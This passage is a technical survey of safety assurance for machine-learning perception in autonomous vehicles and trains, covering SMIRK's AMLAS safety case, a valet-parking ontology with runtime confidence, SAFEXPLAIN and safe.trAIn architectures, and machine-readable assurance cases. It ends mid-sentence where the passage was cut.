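SMIRK, an emergency brake that stops a simulated car for pedestrians, has a complete safety case for its network, supported by 34 documents and other records. The rover's published safety case, by comparison, has only two goals. SMIRK's developers wrote their case as ordinary text and diagrams. In a later study of automated valet parking, researchers put the hazards, the operating conditions and the argument into a formal model. Software can query this model and use it to recalculate confidence while the car drives.

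### A brake for one pedestrian at a time

Swedish companies and the research institute RISE developed SMIRK in a two-year project and published the code, the data and the safety case. As Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023), in *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, describe it, a radar tracks objects in front of the car. If an object is less than four seconds from a collision, SMIRK does the following:

1. A network with about 7.5 million weights searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
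2. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
3. A few simple rules check whether the detection is physically plausible. Pedestrians do not fly, for example.
4. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes with full force.

SMIRK's monitor, like one of the Vanderbilt monitors, measures unfamiliarity by reconstruction error. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object from then on.

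The team chose a very small ODD. The car drives on a rural single-lane road at up to 70 km/h, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright.

A hazard analysis in line with ISO 21448 identified two hazards. The first is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, who may die, though the driver can still brake. The second is that it brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"), which can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. The monitor is meant to prevent ghost braking.

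### The six stages of AMLAS

The team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. It has six stages, each of which produces one part of the safety case. For each part, York supplies a GSN pattern, an argument with blanks such as "{ML component}" that developers fill in with their own documents. The version that SMIRK used lists 34 artefacts, lettered A to HH.

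| Stage | Artefacts | Main content for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | 7 | System requirement, ODD, descriptions of the system and its network |
| 2. Requirements | 4 | Limits on missed pedestrians and false detections, results of a formal review |
| 3. Data | 9 | Data requirements, three separate datasets, checks of the data |
| 4. Learning | 5 | Trained network, log of design decisions, the developers' own tests |
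| 5. Verification | 4 | Independent tests on data the developers never used |
| 6. Deployment | 5 | Tests of the complete brake, log of known errors |

Twelve of the 34 artefacts are the six patterns and the six finished arguments. The other 22 contain the descriptions, data and results that the arguments refer to. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version of the method, which has 36 artefacts.

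AMLAS specifies what developers must justify but sets no performance thresholds. In the York group's example, a car must detect a stop sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres, report a false sign in fewer than 1% of images, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The example replaces these three requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false signs and badly placed boxes, so a network could reach 0.90 and still violate one of the three requirements. The developers must therefore show that 0.90 is strict enough. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics as one of the method's open questions.

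York designed AMLAS for networks that learn from a fixed set of examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to networks that learn by trial and reward. The paper replaces AMLAS's three datasets with three plans, one each for training, internal testing and independent verification. Its example is a simulated vehicle that must reach its goal before its energy runs out. Because the network controls the whole vehicle, the network's safety requirements are the same as the vehicle's.

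### From the system requirement to a claim about children

The argument itself is in the appendix to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), the earlier version of the paper. The evidence about children shows how its parts connect:

1. *System requirement:* SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
2. *Requirement for the component:* It identifies pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar gives less than four seconds to a collision.
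3. *Robustness requirement:* It does so whatever the pedestrian's size.
4. *Data requirement:* The images represent all types of pedestrian in the ODD, including children.
5. *Data:* A figure of a boy in jeans and a sweatshirt crosses or follows the road in 616 simulated scenarios.
6. *Test result:* Within 80 metres, the network and monitor together found the boy in 50,402 of 50,696 images, or 99.4%.
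7. *GSN claims:* The result supports claim G5.4, that the tests demonstrate the requirements. Through G5.1 (the requirements are satisfied) and the claims of stage 2, this supports G1.1, that the component meets its safety requirements in the ODD.

The result is better than it looks because the training data contained no children. The development data included only three of the eight pedestrian figures: a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual clothes and a businessman. The team kept the boy figure for verification. Engineers from a company not involved in developing the network ran the tests.

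But the evidence about children comes from thousands of images of a single digital boy. They show the same body and clothes from different angles, so they provide little information about, for example, a girl in a winter coat. The data requirement is also ambiguous, so readers have to decide whether it is acceptable that the three datasets together contain every type of pedestrian but the development data do not.

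### The detector and its monitor

The independent tests used 208,884 images. The table compares the results with the limits in the test report.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
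| Groups of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates performance because its total includes images without a pedestrian. If one counts only correct detections and misses, the network found 99.9% of pedestrians within 80 metres without the monitor and 98.0% with it.

The network alone gives too many false detections, so the safety case needs the monitor. The monitor rejected all the simple shapes, such as cubes and pyramids, used to represent objects other than pedestrians. Within 80 metres of the car, it removed 307 false detections but also caused the system to miss 2,762 more pedestrians, all of them less than 50 metres away.

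These extra misses are very unevenly distributed. The verification data contain three figures, and the published results for each one show how many correct detections the monitor rejected:

- Road worker: 2,546
- Boy: 203
- Businesswoman: 13

The monitor therefore rejected the road worker in 3.8% of the images in which the network had found him, probably because none of the three figures in the development data is dressed for road work. The monitor flagged something unfamiliar, as its designers intended, but the road worker is a person inside the ODD. If the monitor rejects him in the first image, SMIRK never brakes for him. The log of known errors lists children and partly hidden pedestrians but not the road worker.

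The last row of the table also shows a mismatch between the written requirement and the test. The requirement allows SMIRK to miss the pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of sequences of five images, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. With the monitor, the figure is 2.3%, so SMIRK passes the test but fails the requirement as written. Without the monitor, it would meet this requirement but fail the one on false detections. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, and the mismatch remained in the paper after peer review.

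### Tests of the complete brake

The team then tested the whole system in 38 simulated scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian and 13 with a simple shape, and repeated them with random changes of up to 10% in the settings. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, it started braking as soon as the radar gave its warning, and it avoided a collision in 23 of them.

In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and SMIRK slowed the car from 11 to 3.1 m/s before impact. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s before hitting her. They took about a second to meet, and braking hard for that whole second would have slowed the car far more. The brakes must have taken effect only just before impact, perhaps because the radar warned late. The test could not detect such a delay because it measured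 only the time between the radar's warning and the braking command.

Borg and colleagues selected the 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations. They say the selection covers every pair of values, such as each type of pedestrian with each walking direction. But six types and five directions already make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot cover them all unless the team excluded some as impossible. For example, no scenario has the road worker walking straight towards the car. He appears in four scenarios, or eight runs counting repetitions. If the monitor rejected him in 3.8% of runs, all eight would still succeed about 75% of the time.

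### What "safe" means here

Borg and colleagues describe the network in SMIRK as "safe given its ODD". This claim covers only the pedestrian recognition component, and only in the simulator. They have not analysed how the argument would apply to a real vehicle, and expect the stages on data and deployment to change the most. The simulator also makes the task easier because its images contain only scripted objects, while a real country road has signposts, animals and shadows that could resemble a person.

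Even for this small ODD, Borg and colleagues found that the safety case became large. The partner companies did not want their names associated with anything that might imply liability, so the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. It also added a notice that SMIRK is for simulators only. Borg and colleagues accept that the missing record weakens the study's validity. An assessor of a real product would want to know who had made each decision.

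### Automated parking: from hazards to operating conditions

An automated valet parking system takes over the car at a drop-off zone, drives it to a free space and parks it. A network detects obstacles, and the moving car must not hit a pedestrian. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) automates the maintenance of an assurance case for this system, because each new version of the detector requires an updated case. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) adds a formal model of the ODD and a confidence value that changes as the car drives.

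SMIRK's developers chose their ODD to keep the project manageable. For the parking system, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derive the ODD from the hazards:

1. They draw an "ability graph", which shows what each ability of the car depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for example, depends on the weather and the light.
2. They take a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, and list the events that lead to it and the events that follow from it.
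3. They arrange these events in a fault tree and attach operating conditions to each. Fog and a low sun affect detection, while a wet surface affects braking.
4. They give each condition measurable limits. Rain is heavy from 0.77 cm per hour, and the fourth of five grades of fog means a visibility of 60 to 244 metres.

This gives every condition in the ODD a recorded reason. If a reviewer asks why the ODD limits fog, the answer is a chain of events that ends in a collision. It also means the ODD will omit any condition that nobody connected with a hazard.

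They then refine the limits by training a decision tree on simulation runs, but the published example contradicts itself. A car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain, with the other values within the stated ranges, is outside the ODD under one rule because its speed exceeds 43.79 km/h, but inside it under the next because its speed exceeds 56.64 km/h and there is little rain. That speed is also too high for valet parking. If fog is measured as visibility in metres, as in the paper, another pair of rules allows heavy rain in fog but forbids it in clearer air.

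### Hazards, conditions and goals in one vocabulary

The results go into an ontology, a formal vocabulary with rules that a reasoning program can apply. Nolte and Maurer also used an ontology, but mainly to define modelling terms. The parking ontology covers the safety argument and the confidence calculation as well. It builds on OpenODD, an industry vocabulary for operating conditions, and the paper lists 48 rules.

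Most of the rules fix what a link may connect. A chain for fog might look like this:

- The event "detection of the object" *has the operating condition* dense fog.
- This event *triggers* the hazardous event "failure to detect the object".
- The top-level goal of the argument *is related to* that hazardous event.
- The goal *is supported by* further goals and, at the end, by evidence about the data, the network and the tests.
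- Each of these pieces of evidence *has a confidence* that a probability calculation supplies.

A program can follow this chain in either direction. If the developers change the limit for fog, a query can list every hazard, goal and piece of evidence that the change affects. SMIRK's text contains many of the same connections, but a reader has to trace them through requirement numbers and artefact letters in the paper and code repository.

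### One confidence update

The confidence calculation uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of uncertain quantities with a table of probabilities for each. Its structure comes from the fault tree, and the probabilities come from experts or simulation runs. Separate parts of the network cover the training data, the detector's own uncertainty and the tests.

To measure the detector's uncertainty, the software runs it several times on the same image, each time with some neurons switched off at random. If the answers vary widely, the detector is unsure. (The method's name is Monte Carlo dropout.)

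A much reduced example with invented numbers shows how an update works. It asks whether the detector is currently adequate. Experts estimate that it is adequate 98% of the time without heavy rain and 80% of the time in heavy rain, and that it rains heavily 10% of the time. Before the car has any information, its confidence is

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.962.

The rain sensor now reports heavy rain, and confidence drops to 0.80. The repeated runs then give widely varying answers. Suppose this happens in 10% of cases when the detector is adequate and in 60% when it is not. Bayes' rule gives

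0.80 × 0.10 / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.40.

If the answers had agreed, confidence would have risen to 0.90, even in heavy rain. The car could therefore keep driving in rain when the detector works well and stop when it does not, whereas a fixed ODD limit would require the same response in both cases.

The result is sensitive to the experts' estimates. If they had put the detector's adequacy in heavy rain at 90% instead of 80%, the final confidence would be 0.60. A car that stops when confidence is below 0.50 would then drive on, whereas it would stop with the 80% estimate.

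One of the measures behind the published calculation is also doubtful. To judge whether the training data are complete, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance divide the number of times relevant scenarios appear in the data by the total number of samples. This ratio measures how common the relevant scenarios are, but not how many different ones the data cover, so a data set consisting only of a thousand nearly identical images of one pedestrian in fog would score 100%.

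### What the parking study tested

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance built a tool called Open-DSC for the whole process and connected the calculation to a car in the CARLA driving simulator. A script changed the weather while the car drove, and the software calculated a confidence value from the weather, the type of road and the car's speed.

This demonstrates that the parts work together. The paper does not report the number of runs, the detector's error rates or any comparison between confidence and actual mistakes. It also does not give the confidence value at which the car should slow down or stop. SMIRK's evidence has faults, but a reader can find them because Borg and colleagues published many results.

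### What a machine can check, and what it costs

| Question | SMIRK's text | Parking ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Does every claim lead to evidence? | A reader follows the artefact letters | A query follows the links |
| Which claims depend on fog? | A reader searches the documents | A query lists them |
| Does the test use the required limit? | A reader must notice that 99% and 3% do not match | A query could compare them, but the 48 rules include no element for a test limit |
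| Is the evidence convincing? | A reader judges | A reader judges |

A formal model helps most with the mismatch in SMIRK's requirement, but only if engineers enter both limits as numbers. In the parking paper's example, the limit for heavy rain is a label, "≥ 0.77". A reasoning program cannot infer from a label that 0.9 exceeds the limit, so another program has to interpret it. A program could also easily find the contradictory speed rules, but only after someone had translated them into the same logic.

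The ontology also handles mistakes differently from a modelling language's metamodel. If an engineer attaches an operating condition to a test result, although only events may have one, a modelling tool would reject the link. A program that reasons over the ontology instead infers that the test result is an event. It reports a contradiction only if another rule prohibits anything from being both, and none of the 48 rules does. The program also treats missing information as unknown rather than false, so a goal without evidence causes no error. Engineers have to look for such gaps with separate queries, which the parking software supports.

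Neither paper reports working hours. An industry consortium worked on SMIRK for two years, and the work included the software itself, two formal document inspections and 185 GB of data. Building a formal model would add to this work and replace little of it, since someone still has to collect the data and run the tests.

Filling in the probability tables alone can be a large task. The parking study divides vehicle lighting into two ranges, ambient light into five, rain into three, fog into five, snow into three and speed into three. If one quantity depended directly on all six, experts would have to fill in 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 1,350 rows. They can reduce this by first combining rain, fog and snow into "weather", and the two kinds of light into "lighting". If each summary has two values, 67 rows are enough in total, but the calculation can no longer represent a problem specific to one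 combination of conditions, such as fog in headlights.

### Does a confidence number mean anything?

A numerical confidence value can record a gradual loss of trust in a safety claim, which a text argument can't do well. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that an observation can only refute a claim in a text argument or leave it unchanged. With a number, a fleet operator can watch a trend and intervene early, and an auditor can see which observations affected which claim.

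They also address a weakness of ordinary probabilities. A confidence of 0.5 may mean that half of a thousand tests failed or that nobody has run any tests. Their method, based on subjective logic, uses three values that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Their example is a network that detects traffic cones around roadworks. It found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, which gives

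- belief: 2,334 / (2,334 + 106 + 2) = 0.956
- disbelief: 106 / 2,442 = 0.043
- uncertainty: 2 / 2,442 = 0.001

The added 2 represents the doubt before any tests, when uncertainty would be 1. Herd and colleagues then add some uncertainty by hand because the dataset may be flawed.

While the simulated car drives, a monitor examines ten images at a time. An image counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. Images without violations raise belief slowly, while violations lower it immediately. If two of the ten images are violations, adding the counts alone would leave belief at 0.955. The method then moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations, here 2/12. Applying that share directly would lower belief to about 0.80.

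Herd and colleagues chose this strong reaction because a violation should prompt quick action, and they state that it departs from Bayes' rule. The choice makes sense for an alarm, but it means that 0.80 no longer estimates how often the network finds a cone, or how often anything else happens.

The calculation also combines test results measured per cone with monitoring results measured per image. A network that missed 40% of the cones in every image would never cause a violation, so confidence in its performance would keep rising. Herd and colleagues warn that the method depends on well-chosen thresholds and assumes that successive groups of images are independent.

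Numbers higher up in an argument are even harder to interpret. If a safety case needed all 34 of its artefacts to be sound, and each independently had a 99% chance of being sound, the whole case would have a 71% chance of being sound. Splitting the same evidence into 68 artefacts, each still at 99%, would reduce this to 50%. Dividing the argument more carefully would therefore make it seem less trustworthy. The artefacts are not independent, but nobody knows how strongly their faults are related.

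A confidence number also accounts only for the doubts someone has entered. Nothing in SMIRK's requirements indicated that a road worker's clothes would affect the monitor, so a calculation based on those requirements would have given high confidence for the road worker too.

The objections are strongest against a single number for a whole safety case. For a narrow claim, such as "the detector finds pedestrians in heavy rain", engineers can test whether the reported confidence matches how often the claim is true. They would collect the moments when the software reported a confidence of about 0.8 and count how often the detector was adequate. If it was adequate close to 80% of the time, and other confidence values match as well, the car can reasonably use the number to decide when to slow down. Neither group reports such a test, although both worked in CARLA, which records the true position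 of every pedestrian and cone.

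## Reusable designs and processes from two European programmes

SMIRK's developers spent two years on one simulated brake for one kind of road. Developers of other products also need components that monitor the network, a list of dangerous situations and a test plan. Two European programmes tried to make this work reusable across products. SAFEXPLAIN, an EU project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025, developed standard architectures and tried them on trains, cars and spacecraft. Confiance.ai, a French research programme, modelled the engineering process.

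### Grading designs by their reliance on the network

A safety architecture pattern is a general arrangement of components for handling a recurring kind of fault. The runway-sign reader, with two networks and a monitor that compares them, follows one such pattern. SAFEXPLAIN's patterns differ in how much of the safety function depends on the network. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, distinguishes three roles for the network. The table applies these roles to the hospital shuttle.

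| Role of the network | In the shuttle | If the network misses a person |
|---|---|---|
| Adds information related to safety | Marks people on a remote supervisor's screen, while a laser scanner and ordinary software control the brakes | The scanner still stops the shuttle |
| Intervenes in safety management | Lowers the speed near people, but cannot override the scanner | The shuttle approaches too fast, and the scanner has to stop it in time |
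| Performs the safety function | Decides alone whether the path is clear | The shuttle hits the person unless another component notices the error |

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that offers guidance but is not a standard, has a similar scale. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) explain its six usage levels in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. At level A1, the AI makes automated decisions within a safety function. At level D, it is outside the safety function and cannot affect it. The technical report also sorts AI by how far developers can use existing safety techniques to build and review it: fully (class I), partly (class II) or not at all (class III). At level D, existing techniques are enough.

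Flehmig and colleagues designed a level D system for ships that take on hydrogen fuel. It estimates the size of a leak and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate conventional system closes the valves when the gas reaches its flammable limit, regardless of the forecast. The average error in the forecast concentration is about 0.018. If this is a fraction of the air by volume, it equals 1.8%, almost half of the 4% at which hydrogen can ignite. The forecast may be useful as a warning, but it would be a poor trigger for the shutdown. Both systems use the same sensor readings, so a faulty sensor could cause errors in both.

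### From camera image to brake command

Agirre, Yarza and Abella present a modular architecture for SAFEXPLAIN's kind of system and apply it to three patterns of increasing complexity. They took inspiration from the E-gas concept, which carmakers use for electronic throttles. E-gas has three levels:

- *Level 1* calculates the engine's torque from the position of the pedal.
- *Level 2* separately calculates the highest permissible torque and intervenes if level 1 exceeds it.
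- *Level 3* checks the processor by sending it test questions from another chip.

The space company AIKO, one of SAFEXPLAIN's six partners, used "Safety Pattern 2", which combines redundancy, diagnostics and supervision, according to AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN*. The project planned to use a pattern for driverless trains too. AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes the task as finding people and obstacles on the track and near the doors, and estimating their positions. On a train, the parts of such a pattern would work roughly as follows:

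1. *Diagnostics* check that the camera and computer are working and that images arrive on time. A frozen image could show an empty track indefinitely.
2. *Redundant inference* runs several versions of the network on the same scene.
3. *Supervision* looks for three reasons to distrust the result. The image may be unlike the training data, the network may be unreliable on this input although it looks familiar, or the image may contain too little information, as when one object hides another.
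4. *The decision function* combines the detections with these warnings and decides whether the train may continue.
5. *Safety control* starts the fallback, in this case braking, if a check fails.

The redundancy needs no extra hardware. *Safexplain*, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which coordinated the project, describes software that runs networks "redundantly and with diversity", so that a single hardware fault or wrong prediction is less likely to cause a failure. For example, one copy of a network might process the original image and another a slightly shifted one. A random hardware fault would probably affect the two copies differently, but both would have the same gaps in what the network had learned. As with the sign reader, developers would have to measure how often the versions are wrong together.

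They also have to choose a voting rule. Suppose each of three versions misses 5% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 1% of clear images, and their errors are independent.

| The train brakes if an obstacle is reported by | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At least one version | 0.0125% | 2.97% |
| At least two versions | 0.725% | 0.0298% |
| All three versions | 14.3% | 0.0001% |

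The pattern does not determine which row is right. A train that brakes on 3% of clear images could not keep to a timetable, and a rule that misses 14% of obstacles is worse than a single network.

The fallback also depends on the vehicle. At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), a train that brakes at 1 m/s² after a one-second delay needs 28 + 386 = 414 metres to stop. If its camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall at that distance appears only about 8 pixels tall (1.7 × 2,000 / 414). The hospital shuttle could use the same pattern and stop within 3.3 metres.

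### A network that proposes a path

CLEARSY (2026), a French company that develops safety-critical railway systems, describes a design that relies much less on its network. The system calculates how far the track ahead is free, and its main safety requirement is that the result never exceeds the true distance. It works in three steps:

1. A network marks the path of the free track in the camera image.
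2. Conventional software scans the image along the two lines the network found. It checks whether they could be rails 1,435 mm apart, given the camera's geometry and the steepest slopes and tightest curves on the railway.
3. The software calculates the distance to the end of the verified path.

The network learned from 650 images made with a train simulator game and reached an accuracy of about 90%. This would be far too low if the network performed the safety function alone. In this design, the check should reject any wrong path the network proposes, and the train then slows down or stops unnecessarily. The safety argument therefore depends mainly on the check, which engineers can review like any other program.

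The geometry is simple, but small errors in the image matter. In a straight view along level track, two rails at distance d appear

w = f × 1.435 / d

pixels apart, where f is the focal length in pixels. With the same camera as before, a gap of 7 pixels means 410 metres, a gap of 8 pixels means 359 metres, and a gap of 6 means 478. If the measurement could be wrong by one pixel, the software must assume the wider gap and the shorter distance.

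The check could accept a neighbouring track, because its rails are also 1,435 mm apart. CLEARSY notes that the requirement needs more detail where there are several tracks. The check might also miss a low object between the rails, because both rails could still be visible.

### What the three case studies demonstrated

SAFEXPLAIN's space study has the most specific published result. A network estimates a satellite's position and orientation from greyscale images as another spacecraft approaches it. In a live demonstration, the team added sensor noise, delayed some images and disturbed the network. AIKO reports that the diagnostics detected all of these anomalies while the safety control kept assessing whether docking was possible. It does not give the number of anomalies, the false-alarm rate or the error in the estimated position. The demonstration shows that the components respond to deliberately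 introduced faults, but not how they respond to faults nobody anticipated.

The automotive study runs in the CARLA simulator. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) includes the code and describes a perception component that finds lanes and objects, a decision component with fixed rules for braking and warnings, and a supervision component that monitors perception quality. The description contains no error rates.

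The 2023 plan for rail was to detect obstacles, but insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes the rail version of a smaller demonstrator, the Core Demo, as detecting anomalies in signalling or on-board equipment. Neither source gives a detection rate, so they provide no evidence that the pattern makes a train's obstacle detection safer.

ISO 21448 calls for car developers to look for triggering conditions. The project also published exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), which covers cars, railways and aerospace. Each scenario describes how the intended function works in a particular situation. A developer can use the catalogue to find omissions, but it does not show how often each situation occurs on a new route. Exida specialises in functional safety, but it was a partner in the project, not an independent assessor.

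According to CORDIS, outside assessors, described only as "relevant entities in the domain", had judged the project's safety lifecycle positively by March 2024. This lifecycle covers the choice of training and validation data, the training, and the use of the network in operation. They assessed the process about a year and a half before the final demonstrations, so their judgement cannot count as approval of any of the three systems.

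### Germany's driverless regional train

Germany's safe.trAIn project, which ended in March 2025, concentrated on one product, a driverless regional train. *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI-based perception on railways had no specific standards or established development process. The project therefore produced a safety architecture with requirements, a concept for the assurance case, test criteria, a virtual test field and two project standards.

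As part of the project, the team built SafAIre, a web platform for testing networks. According to *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)*, users upload a network, the platform runs it on standardised test data and simulated faults, and it produces a tamper-proof report. The team tried it with real datasets and with networks such as YOLO v7, a widely used object detector. Two suppliers could use the platform to compare their detectors on the same tests. The report shows that nobody altered the result, but the test data may still differ from conditions on the line where the train will run.

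Operating conditions need a similar check while the train runs. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, developed a method called PROWL for finding objects that do not belong to the ODD. It could warn of a fallen tree that the obstacle detector was not trained to recognise, though developers would first have to define which objects belong on or beside the track.

In a talk abstract published by SCSC, Lennart Kilian of Siemens Mobility says that the project "demonstrated routes to a viable safety case". This wording is suitably cautious, since a route is less than a completed safety case. The project evaluated several detectors and listed AI-specific safety concerns. Its results are more directly useful to a rail company than SAFEXPLAIN's, because the requirements, tests and standards all concern the same train. SAFEXPLAIN's software is easier to transfer to other industries, but it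 leaves more of the railway work to the developer.

### Documents, running code and models

SAFEXPLAIN published its patterns mainly as documents and running software. CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI* lists a report that defines the patterns and others on requirements, platforms and the safety lifecycle, but no SysML, AADL or Capella models. The development process, SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024), is an annex that developers apply alongside their existing functional safety management, the procedures a company uses to plan and control safety work.

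The patterns also exist as code. The project's middleware, SAFEXPLAIN (2025), includes blocks for supervision, decisions, diagnostics and safety control, with what the project calls "toy" examples from the three industries. Developers can replace individual blocks and run the result. But running code does not record the assumptions behind a pattern, so a query could not retrieve, for instance, whether the supervision block must have its own power supply.

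Other groups have written patterns in a form that a program can check. *Less Manual Work for Safety Engineers* (2020) introduces SafPat, a language in which engineers describe a system as a list of logical facts. In its adaptive cruise control example, `cp(acc)` declares the component `acc`, `subcp(ds,acc)` makes `ds` part of `acc`, and `ch(dsaccm,ds,accm)` declares a channel between `ds` and `accm`. The fact `safMon` describes a safety monitor by naming the component it watches and the inputs and outputs of both. An automatic prover can then reason about the design. For example, given a rule that a monitor must not share a processor with the component it watches, a program could find every violation.

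Dantas, Munaro and colleagues, in *A Model-based System Engineering Plugin for Safety Architecture Pattern Synthesis*, go further and place patterns in a system model automatically. They note that safety experts normally choose manually which pattern to use and where. SAFEXPLAIN's patterns address neural networks more directly, but without such a model, an engineer has to copy them from the report into the design and check the result by eye.

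### The engineering process as a model

Confiance.ai modelled the engineers' work instead of the vehicle. It used Arcadia, a systems engineering method from the French defence and aerospace company Thales, and Capella, the open-source tool for it. Arcadia describes a system from four increasingly concrete perspectives. *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems* (Awadid, Robert and Langlois) applies these perspectives to a software workbench for developing neural networks.

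| Perspective | For the hospital shuttle | For Confiance.ai's workbench |
|---|---|---|
| Operational analysis | Visitors need to cross the grounds | The activities and processes of the engineers |
| System analysis | The shuttle detects people and stops | The services the workbench must offer |
| Logical architecture | A detector, a monitor and a brake controller | The abstract parts of the workbench |
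| Physical architecture | A particular camera, computer and brake | The software tools themselves |

Awadid and colleagues took the overall structure from draft standards, including one for aviation now called ARP6983. They filled in the details by reading the programme's research documents and interviewing its researchers. The result is a V-shaped process for the system, with a W-shaped one for the network, as in EASA's guidance.

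The metamodel separates an activity from its use in a process, so engineers can define an activity such as "disturb the test images" once and use it in several processes. It also records the role responsible for an activity and the items that pass from one activity to the next. Capella could not represent all these concepts and links, so the programme had a plug-in developed for it.

### Testing robustness before proving it

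The worked example is the evaluation of a trained network's robustness. It uses three diagrams, each of which enlarges one step of the diagram above:

1. The full engineering cycle contains the step "evaluate the trained ML model".
2. One part of this step evaluates robustness, first by testing and then by formal verification.
3. The testing phase is divided into basic activities, each with a method or tool that the programme developed or recommends.

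To test a network's robustness, engineers disturb its input data and measure how far its behaviour departs from normal. Confiance.ai recommends attempting a formal proof of robustness only after good test results, because proofs require a lot of resources.

Testing before attempting a proof makes sense. If engineers darken 1,000 of the shuttle's images by an amount the network should tolerate, and the output changes for 30 of them, those 30 already provide counterexamples to N(x′) = N(x). Trying to prove local robustness there would be wasted effort. For the other 970, a different small disturbance might still change the output. A proof could rule that out, but the unchanged output may still be wrong.

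An engineer who follows the process model will find the test, its place in the sequence and the recommended tool, but the model does not specify the size of the disturbance or the acceptable number of changed outputs. The concepts that Awadid and colleagues map to Capella do not include hazards, safety claims or evidence. To use the model for an assurance case, engineers would have to link each activity's output to the claim it supports, for example through a solution in GSN.

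When Awadid and colleagues published the paper in 2024, they had modelled mainly the operational analysis and not yet every step of the cycle. Researchers had tried each method on its own use case but had not tested several methods in sequence on the same one. Problems often arise in moving from one method to the next. For example, a robustness test may use image formats or operating limits that differ from those in the data requirements.

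### What a new product can inherit

Reuse helps most by preventing omissions. A team that starts from a pattern, a catalogue and a process model is less likely to forget the check for frozen images or the robustness test. This guarantees that the known steps are listed, but not that they are completed, unless somebody checks that each has a result.

| Reused item | What the new product inherits | What its developers still have to show |
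|---|---|---|
| Safety pattern | Components and connections that deal with known faults | The components fail independently, and the fallback is safe in this vehicle |
| Supervision software | Code that others have already used | Its missed and false alarms with this network and camera |
| Scenario catalogue | Situations that other engineers identified | The list covers the new ODD, and the tests reflect how often each situation occurs |
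| Process model | Activities, their order and suitable tools | The results meet limits derived from the product's hazards |
| Test platform | Common measures and repeatable tests | The test data resemble the place of use |

Certificates for a process have the same limit. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's document on AI. The certificate covers the management processes at the research and development centre of Dongfeng, a Chinese carmaker. The centre can reuse these processes for its next car, but the certificate does not cover the error rate of any network in that car.

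Sharing components also spreads their faults. If a common supervision library does not detect delayed images, every train, car and spacecraft that uses it has the same weakness. But anyone who finds a fault in one product can warn the makers of the others, provided those makers have recorded which version they use. Some faults come from the training data rather than the shared code. SMIRK's monitor rejected a road worker because of the pedestrian figures in its training data, so a manufacturer that reused the monitor's design with other data would have to test which pedestrians its own version wrongly rejects.

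## Producing and reviewing the assurance case by machine

Developers who reuse a pattern or a process still need an assurance case for their own product, and they must revise it each time they retrain the network. Much of this work is clerical, such as finding every claim that relied on an old test report. Engineering tools can automate some of it, and language models can draft and criticise the argument.

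### Claims that lead to model elements

In an ordinary GSN diagram, a solution only names a document, such as "brake test report", so a reviewer has to find it and check that it is current. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), an OMG standard, makes these references machine-readable. An assurance case in SACM has separate packages for the argument, its terminology and its "artifacts", which are records of evidence and engineering files.

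Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, built a development method around SACM. Their tool, ACME, stores GSN diagrams as SACM models. An artifact record in ACME can contain:

- the type of file, such as a spreadsheet, a state machine or a formal proof
- its location
- the metamodel or other information needed to read it
- a rule, which is a short program that returns true or false

A solution in the argument refers to a record of the evidence. When an engineer selects "evaluate", ACME follows the links from the argument, runs the rules and marks any evidence that fails them. It sends formal proofs to Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

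The group's example is an underwater vehicle whose safety software slows it down near obstacles. One rule reads a spreadsheet of possible faults in the power supply of the proximity sensor. It calculates

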